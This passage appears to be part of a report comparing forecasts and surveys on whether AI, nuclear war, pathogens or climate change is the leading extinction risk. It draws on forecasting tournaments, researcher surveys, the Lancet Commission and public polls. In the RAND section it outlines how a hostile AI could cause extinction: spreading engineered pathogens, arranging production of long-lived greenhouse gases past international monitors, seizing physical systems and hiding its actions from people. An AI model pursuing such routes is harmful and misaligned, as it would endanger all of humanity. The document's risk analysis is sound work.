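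The institute followed up with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, the same two groups whose forecasts for 2100 stood at 25% and 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each, and Karger told the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that by the end they understood one another's arguments, but their forecasts barely changed. The researchers then looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might settle the disagreement, and estimated that learning the answer to the best one would narrow the 25-point gap by about one percentage point.

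The deadlock matters more for the catastrophe ranking than for the extinction ranking. Superforecasters and specialists both already ranked AI as the top extinction risk, so agreement would have changed the estimated probability but not AI's first place. For catastrophe, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI and the specialists did the reverse, so the order would have depended on which group adopted the other's figures.

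The participants' scores don't clearly favor either the superforecasters or the experts. Those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every kind of risk. The median for AI extinction was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (five people). The 0.074% for nuclear war comes from all the superforecasters, and the top scorers gave lower numbers for nuclear war too, so comparing it with the 0.088% doesn't show that AI's lead vanishes among the best forecasters. Hadshar also urges caution about the scores because superforecasters won mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small circle who had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally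 accurate on ordinary questions that resolved by mid-2025.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fragile the world is in general, which has little effect on how the risks rank. But the order changes among the most optimistic forecasts. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 5th percentile of the non-zero forecasts is about seven times higher for nuclear extinction than for AI extinction.

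### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Generalists other than superforecasters have also estimated these risks on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build a public record. Its Ragnarok series covers global catastrophes by cause. Hadshar lists the site's forecasts for 2100 as 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity and 1.9% for extinction from AI. Williams lists a 2021 Metaculus figure of 0.17% for a biological disaster that kills more than 95% of people.

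If the two severe outcomes are close enough to compare, Metaculus forecasts put the risk from AI at about 11 times the risk from pathogens. The ratio was about 32 to 1 for the XPT superforecasters, counting natural and engineered pathogens together, and 3 to 1 for the domain experts. All three groups ranked AI above pathogens, but by very different margins. Metaculus users also thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to lead to extinction than the superforecasters did. Their 1.9% probability of extinction from AI was nearly half their 3.99% probability of an AI catastrophe, while for the superforecasters the share was 18%.

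On Metaculus's extinction questions, users who forecast survival can only gain points, because nobody would be left to reward those who forecast extinction. This should push estimates down, but as much for pathogens and nuclear war as for AI, so it distorts the probability estimates more than the ranking of the risks.

Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong competitive records, was far more worried about AI than the XPT superforecasters. Thirteen of its members put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came before the kind of advanced AI they had in mind. The superforecasters' nearest figure was 2.13%, about a twelfth as high. Some of the gap comes from the questions. The superforecasters' figure was for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, while a takeover need not kill anyone. Samotsvety's assumption about earlier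 catastrophes also raises its number a little. These differences are very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The Samotsvety question covered only AI, so the 25% estimate doesn't show how these forecasters would rank AI against other risks. But for nuclear war to match it, they would have to think nuclear war more than six times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the XPT superforecasters did. The estimate also undermines the explanation that the XPT found generalists with good records calm about AI and only specialists alarmed. After running a 2023 forecasting contest, the blogger Scott Alexander singled out both Samotsvety and Metaculus for their performance, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical XPT superforecaster.

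### After October 2022

The superforecasters' estimate for AI was low partly because they believed very advanced AI was a long way off. In the survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that, by 2070, cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labour completely or would transform the world as profoundly. The organisers then asked them to suppose that such systems arrived by that date. The 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. (The first figure is below 0.38% because not everybody completed the survey.) The AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

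So a superforecaster who has since come to expect such systems by 2070 should, by the group's own reasoning, have raised their estimate a good part of the way towards 1%. There is reason to think many should have, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both sides underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters especially. If the nuclear estimate stayed the same, an AI estimate of 1% would put the risk of extinction from AI at about 13 times that from nuclear war, instead of 5 times.

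The effect on the catastrophe ranking could be bigger, because AI and nuclear war are much closer there. AI would overtake nuclear war if the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for AI slightly less than doubled. Their estimate for extinction from AI more than quadrupled when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive. The organisers did not ask for a catastrophe estimate under the same assumption, and some superforecasters might now rate nuclear war higher too. Even so, the 2022 catastrophe ranking looks like the tournament result most likely to change.

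Newer forecasts only partly fill the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts repeatedly, gave a median of 2% in 2026 for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. Four years earlier, the XPT's AI experts had given 5% for the same date. The drop probably reflects a difference in who was asked, since AI progressed rapidly in those four years and the XPT had recruited partly through organisations devoted to existential risk. The panel's figure is almost identical to the XPT superforecasters' 1.83% for nuclear war by 2050, so a table that mixed the two sources would show AI and nuclear war tied for first place. That ranking would be unreliable because it would compare AI specialists in 2026 with generalists in 2022.

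In the institute's September 2026 forecasts from four leading AI models, AI accounted for about seven-tenths of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2050, which would put it clearly ahead of nuclear war. In the XPT superforecasters' medians for 2050, AI's 0.73% was about a fifth of the 3.85% total. One would expect AI's share to rise after four years of AI progress. But the models' training data very probably include Ord's table, the XPT results and much commentary on both, so their agreement with the people who rank AI first is weak evidence that those people are right.

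## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety specialists

XPT participants forecast several dangers, so their answers can be ranked. Most surveys of AI specialists cover only AI, so they show how worried the specialists are about it but not which danger they would put first. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity might think nuclear war is half as likely to do so, or twice as likely.

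### From one estimate to a ranking

The obvious way to fill the gap is to borrow the missing number from someone else. The best-known figure from AI researchers is a median of 5%, from a 2023 survey, for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Next to Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, that gives AI a lead of 50 to 1. But the comparison assumes that AI researchers agree with Ord about nuclear war, and the survey's organisers never asked them. The size of AI's lead, and even its first place, depends on what they would have answered:

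| Nuclear figure AI researchers might give | Why they might give it | Result against 5% for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | They agree with Ord | AI leads 50 to 1 |
| 0.55% | They agree with the XPT's nuclear specialists | AI leads 9 to 1 |
| 1% | They are as gloomy about nuclear war as about AI, compared with superforecasters | AI leads 5 to 1 |
| 5% | They give both dangers the same round number | Tie |
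| 10% | They think nuclear war the bigger danger | Nuclear war leads 2 to 1 |

The table's 1% for nuclear war assumes that the researchers are more pessimistic than the XPT superforecasters by the same factor for both risks. The researchers' 5% for AI is about 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 13 times the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war is about 1%. Because both estimates rise by the same factor, AI's lead over nuclear war stays at about 5 to 1.

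For nuclear war to tie with AI, AI researchers would have to be 68 times as pessimistic as the superforecasters about nuclear war but only 13 times as pessimistic about AI. That seems unlikely, but the XPT's seven biology specialists put extinction from engineered pathogens at 100 times the superforecasters' figure. Someone who has never thought hard about nuclear war might also write down 5% because it is round and feels small. And XPT participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war too. AI in first place is still the better guess, but the researchers never gave the estimates needed to check it.

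The borrowed numbers can also cover different outcomes. The 5% includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while the XPT's nuclear figures cover only extinction. Including disempowerment probably raises the AI figure more than it would raise a nuclear one.

The XPT comes closest to a survey in which AI specialists rate several dangers, since its organisers also asked them about nuclear war and pathogens. But Williams's summary combines their answers on those two subjects with other non-specialists' answers, so it doesn't show how the AI specialists alone would rank the dangers.

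In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, as should reducing risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times as likely as an AI catastrophe could still sign the statement, because it doesn't rank the risks.

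### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 5% median comes from the third in a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

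The organisers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. For one question, 1,321 people estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date by which this had to happen. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. Other respondents answered slightly different wordings of the question, and their medians were 5% or 10%.

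Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. Assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, they divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the extremely bad outcome, with human extinction as the example, a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

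According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers feared the results were biased towards alarm. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its worries about AI. If people who shared those worries were more likely to take part, they could have raised the risk estimates.

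AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives good reasons to doubt that self-selection raised the estimate. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only about 10% described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median. This is a decent defence of the 5% figure, but it doesn't help rank AI against other risks, because even a perfectly representative sample would have answered only about AI.

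AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, a different weakness that matters more for ranking. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind, and the group has the impression that AI researchers often voice more concern about issues other than extinction. Listing the 5% in a table of extinction risks therefore probably overstates what the researchers meant.

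The group ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon, so the 2023 round appears to be the latest with published results. Opinion may well have moved since. In 2023, about 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys' wording differs too much for an exact comparison, but a 2026 median above 5% would not be surprising.

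The level also depends heavily on who answers. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to people at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. With estimates that high, many of these people would probably rank AI first whatever they thought of nuclear war.

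### What researchers name as their biggest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) let researchers describe their worries in their own words. The University College London team objected to asking researchers for probabilities, as the 2023 survey did. They think this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and reveals little about how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

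In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from a list of authors who had posted recent AI papers online, and they analysed 4,260 responses. (The response rate they report, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations.)

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey's key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer, and placed only 3.4% under existential risk.

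That overstates the result. No single worry was common. The largest category, malicious use, made up 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. The team counted worries about keeping AI aligned and under control (4.0%) and about human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the three make up at most 8.4% of answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell under more than one. Not everyone worried about alignment is thinking of the end of humanity, but this wider group is closer to what the 2023 question covered, and it is about as large as the misinformation category.

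The two questions also measure different things, so few researchers may volunteer existential risk as a worry even if their median estimate of its probability is 5%. If 100 researchers all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and all thought that AI was already making misinformation worse, every one of them could sensibly name misinformation as their main worry. The UCL count for existential risk would then be zero, while the median probability would still be 5%.

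In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of 11 AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The same sample gave extinction-level outcomes a 5% median, so greater concern about deepfakes is compatible with a real probability of disaster. The ratings don't rank the scenarios by probability, because a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, disastrous, or both. They also don't compare AI with other risks, since all 11 scenarios involved AI.

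The two surveys may differ partly because they reached different people. The UCL sample included social scientists who study AI and researchers from other fields who use it. In that sample, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, an AI system with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Researchers who doubt that such systems will ever exist have little reason to worry about them. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable and 1% of those who did not.

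Another possible explanation is that researchers don't fully believe their own numbers. The forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* contrasts the survey figures with machine-learning researchers' public statements, which seem far too mild for people who see a sizeable chance that their work ends in catastrophe. A commenter doubted that the figures reflect what the researchers believe after considering everything. If the commenter is right, a researcher could answer 5% on a survey and never act on it. A ranking based on such answers would be less reliable, because a researcher who gave 5% for AI with so little thought might have given the same number for nuclear war.

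The UCL results can't lower AI's ranking either. The question was about concerns about AI, so a researcher who named job losses might still think AI is the most likely cause of human extinction.

### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates of existential risk from AI than AI researchers in general. In an earlier poll of technical safety and strategy researchers, many of them at organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the median answers to two questions about this risk were 20% and 30%. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, answered a survey before the event. They estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their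 answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

The question did not mention AI, so these numbers cover risk from every cause, and Ord's total of 1 in 6 is a better comparison than his 1 in 10 for AI. A respondent who put AI at 12% and nuclear war at 13% could have given the median answer. One attendee wrote that full extinction would be fairly hard, and that most of their probability came from knock-on effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most respondents almost certainly rank AI first, given what they work on, but their answers to this question don't show it.

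Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans no longer existed in their present form. A respondent with either view could report a high probability without expecting an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

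The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. One commenter on the results argued that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a particular outlook, and guessed that this outlook represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. They also complained that attendees had received memos arguing for certain priorities before the poll. An organiser accepted that there was some selection but thought the memos had little influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The commenter titotal added that the selection also affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because people who think it is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

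The attendees did compare several dangers by rating whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for the danger that people use AI to seize power, such as by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards fewer resources for takeover by a misaligned AI system. The question was about where extra effort would help most, so this doesn't mean they thought such a takeover unlikely. One respondent, for example, wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it anyway.

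## Assessments by specialists and institutions outside AI

People who work on public health, defence or disasters compare AI with other dangers, a comparison most surveys of AI researchers leave out. But they seldom give each danger a probability, and they rank dangers first for different reasons. The World Academy of Art and Science compared institutions' risk reports from 1979 to 2026 and found no agreed hierarchy. Financial institutions concentrated on investments, insurers on new liabilities, intelligence agencies on security and development organisations on human welfare. A danger can come first in such a report because it is costly or urgent, even if nobody thinks it is the most likely cause of extinction.

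### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported that two threats could cause human extinction before 2100. One is the malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons, and the other is nuclear war followed by famine. Christopher Murray, a health economist at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, led the commission's dozens of experts. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the 15 other threats the commission named: air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

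The commissioners compared these 15 threats by how much harm governments could still prevent. For each one, they modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100 and calculated the difference in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Obesity came first at 23.1 billion DALYs, about 46 times the toll of COVID-19, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality. The two extinction threats have their own tier at the top of a "pyramid of threats", according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Neither Dockrill nor Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports a ranking between the two.

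The commissioners had no past human extinction to model, so they relied on other people's forecasts. Anderson traces their probabilities for extinction from AI by 2100 to the XPT, in which superforecasters gave 0.4% and AI specialists gave 3%. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, calls the report the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century from current data, but the AI figures were four years old. Counting the commission as another independent group that ranks AI highest would count the XPT twice.

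The pyramid would look different if expected loss of life decided every place in it. Suppose extinction cost each of 8.2 billion people 40 years of healthy life, a total of about 330 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of that is an expected loss of 1.3 billion DALYs, and a 3% chance is an expected loss of about 10 billion, less than half the figure for obesity. (This ignores everyone who would otherwise have been born later, which is the main reason Ord and others treat extinction as a special case.)

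The commission's categories also differ from Ord's. It lists natural pandemics separately but puts biological weapons under malicious AI, so it counts part of Ord's second-ranked risk under AI. Both lists rank AI first, but Ord's entry is mainly about unaligned systems, whereas the commission named people who use AI to do harm.

The commissioners left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to matter before 2100. They also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. Nobody has built an AI system that could wipe out humanity either, but the commissioners may have treated AI differently because forecasters had already supplied numbers for it. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a pre-publication interview with Murray, describes malicious AI as a "wildcard"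 that the commission had to take into account.

The 2100 cut-off may matter for climate change. In Cribb's reading, the commission considers climate breakdown a real extinction risk in later centuries. Under Ord's rule for dating slow disasters, it would count as a risk for this century if the decisive damage happened before 2100.

### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined more directly whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about AI extinction. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They assumed that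 an AI system was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed, without counting the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team first considered nuclear weapons and concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Humans are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

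The hypothetical system would have a better chance of causing extinction with disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer survivors than the XPT's limit of 5,000, a pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening.

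Ordinary climate change failed the test, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. To do this, an AI system would have to arrange their production without international monitors stopping it.

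RAND and the Lancet Commission therefore disagree about which dangers can cause extinction at all:

| Danger | Lancet Commission | RAND, with AI directing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Could cause extinction, with famine | Would probably leave survivors |
| Engineered pathogens | Could cause extinction, as part of malicious AI | Could cause extinction, if the attacker also reached isolated groups |
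| Climate change | Major threat, but not in the extinction tier before 2100 | Could cause extinction only through specially made gases |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Could cause extinction, but too unlikely this century | Not examined |

The disagreement about nuclear war matters most for the ranking. If RAND is right, nuclear war belongs well below AI and engineered pathogens on a list of extinction risks, as it does in Ord's table. The XPT's superforecasters put it above engineered pathogens. An interviewee in Salon's *risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever* (2026) came closer to RAND's view, saying that a few people might survive a full-scale nuclear war but that civilisation would be over.

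RAND's team did not give a probability of extinction from AI. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put it between 0 and 10% by 2100, and that the team doubted such predictions were much use for making policy or reducing risk. Instead, the team listed four things an AI system would need to cause extinction, and concluded that the attempt would fail if any were missing. The system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, get people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

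A list like this doesn't produce a ranking, because the estimated risk depends on the probability given to each requirement. Suppose the four requirements are independent and a system that meets all of them always causes extinction. Someone who gives each requirement a 50% chance gets a 6% risk of extinction, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.01%. The XPT superforecasters' figure for nuclear extinction, 0.074%, lies between the two, so AI ranks first on the first set of guesses and behind nuclear war on the second. The requirements are probably not independent, since a system that is good at deceiving people could also gain control of a chemical plant more easily.

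Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, argues that RAND made extinction look too hard for an AI to cause. An AI system that controlled the world could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a fair criticism of the nuclear finding in particular, because Vermeer expects a successful system to follow up on the initial disaster, yet the team's case against the nuclear route considers only the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The reply gives less reason to raise estimates of extinction by 2100, because it assumes that humanity has lost control and sets no time limit.

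The team's conclusion is more persuasive because its members expected to find no route to extinction. They found two, although they thought both would be immensely hard to carry out. Vermeer still considers pandemics and nuclear war more "real, tangible concerns" than AI doom. That is compatible with the finding that nuclear weapons probably can't kill everyone, since a war that killed half of humanity would be reason enough to worry.

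A year earlier, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) had also compared AI with nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. Congress had chosen all six risks, as AEI's *global existential risks* explains, so AI's inclusion is not evidence of its rank. The law also defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which leaves out a permanent takeover with survivors. Willis and colleagues did discuss AI disempowering humanity, but they also considered how AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, so their AI category overlaps with the risks it would be ranked against.

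### What nuclear specialists estimate

Nuclear specialists have given numerical probabilities, but only for nuclear risk. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, published in 2024 by the Forecasting Research Institute in a study with the Open Nuclear Network, drew on interviews and surveys with 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. Participants also explained how they expected a war to start and estimated how much particular policies would reduce the risk.

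No AI figure in the institute's other surveys matches that question. Its AI panel gave 62% for much smaller disasters and 2% for a far larger one. If the panel is consistent, its answer for 10 million deaths would lie between the two, so it could be lower than the nuclear specialists' 5% or far higher. Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents rated both dangers at thresholds above and below 10 million deaths and judged nuclear war more likely each time, but that was in 2008.

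If the risk stayed constant after 2045, a 5% chance over about 21 years would become about 17% by 2100. The XPT's nuclear specialists implied that roughly 1 in 14 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, which gives a rough extinction risk of 1.2% by 2100. This is probably too high, because the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe was about 80 times higher than 10 million deaths, and a war that kills 10 million people is much less likely to lead to extinction. Even so, the estimate is below the AI specialists' 3%.

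The later study gives less support to AI's first place when the outcome is a catastrophe that most people survive. AI ranked first among the XPT's experts at that threshold partly because the nuclear specialists were only twice as pessimistic as the superforecasters. The later study had about ten times as many nuclear specialists, and they were five times as pessimistic. Applying that ratio to the XPT superforecasters' 4% for nuclear war would give 20%, well above the AI specialists' 12%. The 20% is only illustrative because the two studies used different death tolls and dates, but the experts' ranking of AI above nuclear war at this threshold may depend heavily on which ten or so nuclear specialists joined the tournament.

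### Who knows enough to compare the dangers

One objection to all these assessments is that health economists and nuclear strategists may not know how quickly AI is improving, or how well current systems can deceive people and work without supervision. The objection applies most to the Lancet Commission, which took its AI figures from the 2022 tournament. It applies less to RAND's team, which assumed a capable and hostile system and then asked what it could do with warheads, germs and gases, subjects on which RAND has expertise.

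AI specialists have expertise in only part of the question. To estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, they have to judge both whether an AI system will turn against people and whether it could then reach every isolated island and research station. Work on neural networks helps with the first judgement but hardly at all with the second. An AI specialist who assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill everybody will also rank nuclear war too high.

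Correcting these errors would mostly help AI stay the top-ranked extinction risk. Outsiders who learned how fast AI had advanced would probably raise their estimates of AI extinction risk, and AI specialists who accepted RAND's analysis would lower their estimates of nuclear extinction risk. But RAND's point about survivors has little bearing on whether a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity, and the nuclear specialists' 5% estimate for that outcome is a reason for AI specialists to take nuclear war more seriously.

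## Opinion polls of the public

Few members of the public have careers in any of these dangers, so a poll of ordinary adults should largely avoid the selection effect that may distort the AI safety specialists' ranking.

Pollsters have asked people to compare AI with other threats in several ways. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov showed 1,000 American citizens nine possible causes of human extinction and asked how likely each one was and how much it concerned them. The same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had 2,444 Americans pick the single most likely cause from a list. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked Britons to write down three causes without seeing a list. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, commissioned a poll in five countries on whether each danger is a significant threat and published the results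 in *Existential threats*. YouGov's longest-running question lets people choose up to three causes from a list. YouGov put it to Americans twice in 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence* and in *The Rapture*, a survey about belief in the end of the world.

| Poll | Country and sample | Question | First place | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | US, 1,000 | Rated concern | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% each | 46%, fifth of nine |
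| YouGov, April 2023 | The same people | Rated likelihood | Nuclear weapons, 70% | 44%, seventh of nine |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | US, 2,444 | Single most likely cause | Nuclear war, 42% | 4%, last of five |
| Elsey and Moss, July–August 2024 | Britain, 1,452 | Three causes, unprompted | Climate change, 58% | 9%, seventh at best |
| The Elders, August 2024 | US, Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, 10,659 | Significant threat or not | Climate change, 76% | 60%, last of three |
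| YouGov, August 2025 | US, 1,128 | Up to three causes | Nuclear war, 55% | 16%, fifth of eleven |
| YouGov, September 2025 | US, 1,101 | Up to three causes | Nuclear war, 51% | 12%, seventh of eleven |

AI does not rank first in any of the polls. In Elsey and Moss's survey, at least six categories ranked above AI: climate change, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), cosmic events such as asteroids (25%), natural disasters (10%) and war in general. At least 33% of respondents must have named war in general, because 75% named either war or weapons of mass destruction.

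The Elders' poll is the least useful for ranking extinction risks, because a threat can be significant without threatening everyone. It also used a different question for nuclear weapons, which 58% called a source of insecurity. According to the published summary, people ranked pandemics (71%) below nuclear risks, so AI was probably last of four.

AI's fall from fifth to seventh between August and September 2025 is probably noise. Each poll has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and AI, a religious apocalypse, and volcanoes and tsunamis all scored between 12% and 16% in both. The September respondents had also just answered ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have brought a religious apocalypse to mind. Nuclear war's lead over AI is too large to be noise, since Americans chose it more than three times as often in both months.

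The August results also vary by age and party. AI ranked highest among people under 30, where it came third with 21%, just ahead of a pandemic with 20%. Democrats and Republicans chose nuclear war at almost the same rate, but they differed on climate change and AI. Republicans chose AI more often than climate change (18% against 12%), while Democrats chose climate change far more often than AI (56% against 12%).

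### What each kind of question measures

A poll that allows only one choice can hide a popular second choice. Suppose 60 people out of 100 think nuclear war is the likeliest cause of extinction, 40 think climate change is, and all 100 put AI second. AI comes last with no votes if each person may choose only one cause, but first with 100 votes if each may choose two.

The 2025 polls make it very unlikely that AI is almost everyone's second choice, a possibility that Rethink Priorities' 4% alone does not rule out. More than four-fifths of Americans left AI out when they could choose up to three causes, although they chose only about two on average.

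Rating each cause separately avoids this problem, but the ranking then depends on whether people rate their concern or the likelihood. The same 1,000 Americans put AI fifth for concern but seventh for likelihood, because an asteroid impact and an "act of God" moved ahead of it. An act of God seemed at least somewhat likely to end humanity to 62% of them, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it, perhaps because some believers expect such an end without dreading it.

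"Concerned" is as ambiguous here as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Rethink Priorities noted that some people may also read it as asking how anxious they feel. In its own poll, an estimated 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, so a headline that nearly half the country is concerned about AI ending the human race can suggest more everyday worry than people feel.

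Naming a danger also seems to make people more concerned about it. Early in the 2023 poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons. AI can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined, and YouGov treats the result as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. If naming raises concern about equally for every danger on a list, it increases overall concern without changing the dangers' ranking.

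The size of climate change's lead over AI may depend on whether respondents choose from a list. Elsey and Moss compared the unprompted answers in their survey with a 2023 YouGov poll that gave Britons a list. About 17% chose AI from the list, but only 9% named it unprompted, while 38% chose climate change from the list and 58% named it unprompted. Britons therefore chose AI nearly half as often as climate change when given the list, but named it only about a sixth as often without one.

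The percentages differ partly because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey gave three causes, while most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked two. Giving more answers should have raised AI's share in the unprompted survey, so something else must explain why it was lower. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. In either case, the unprompted question measures which dangers come readily to mind, and a person who forgot AI might still rank it highly once reminded.

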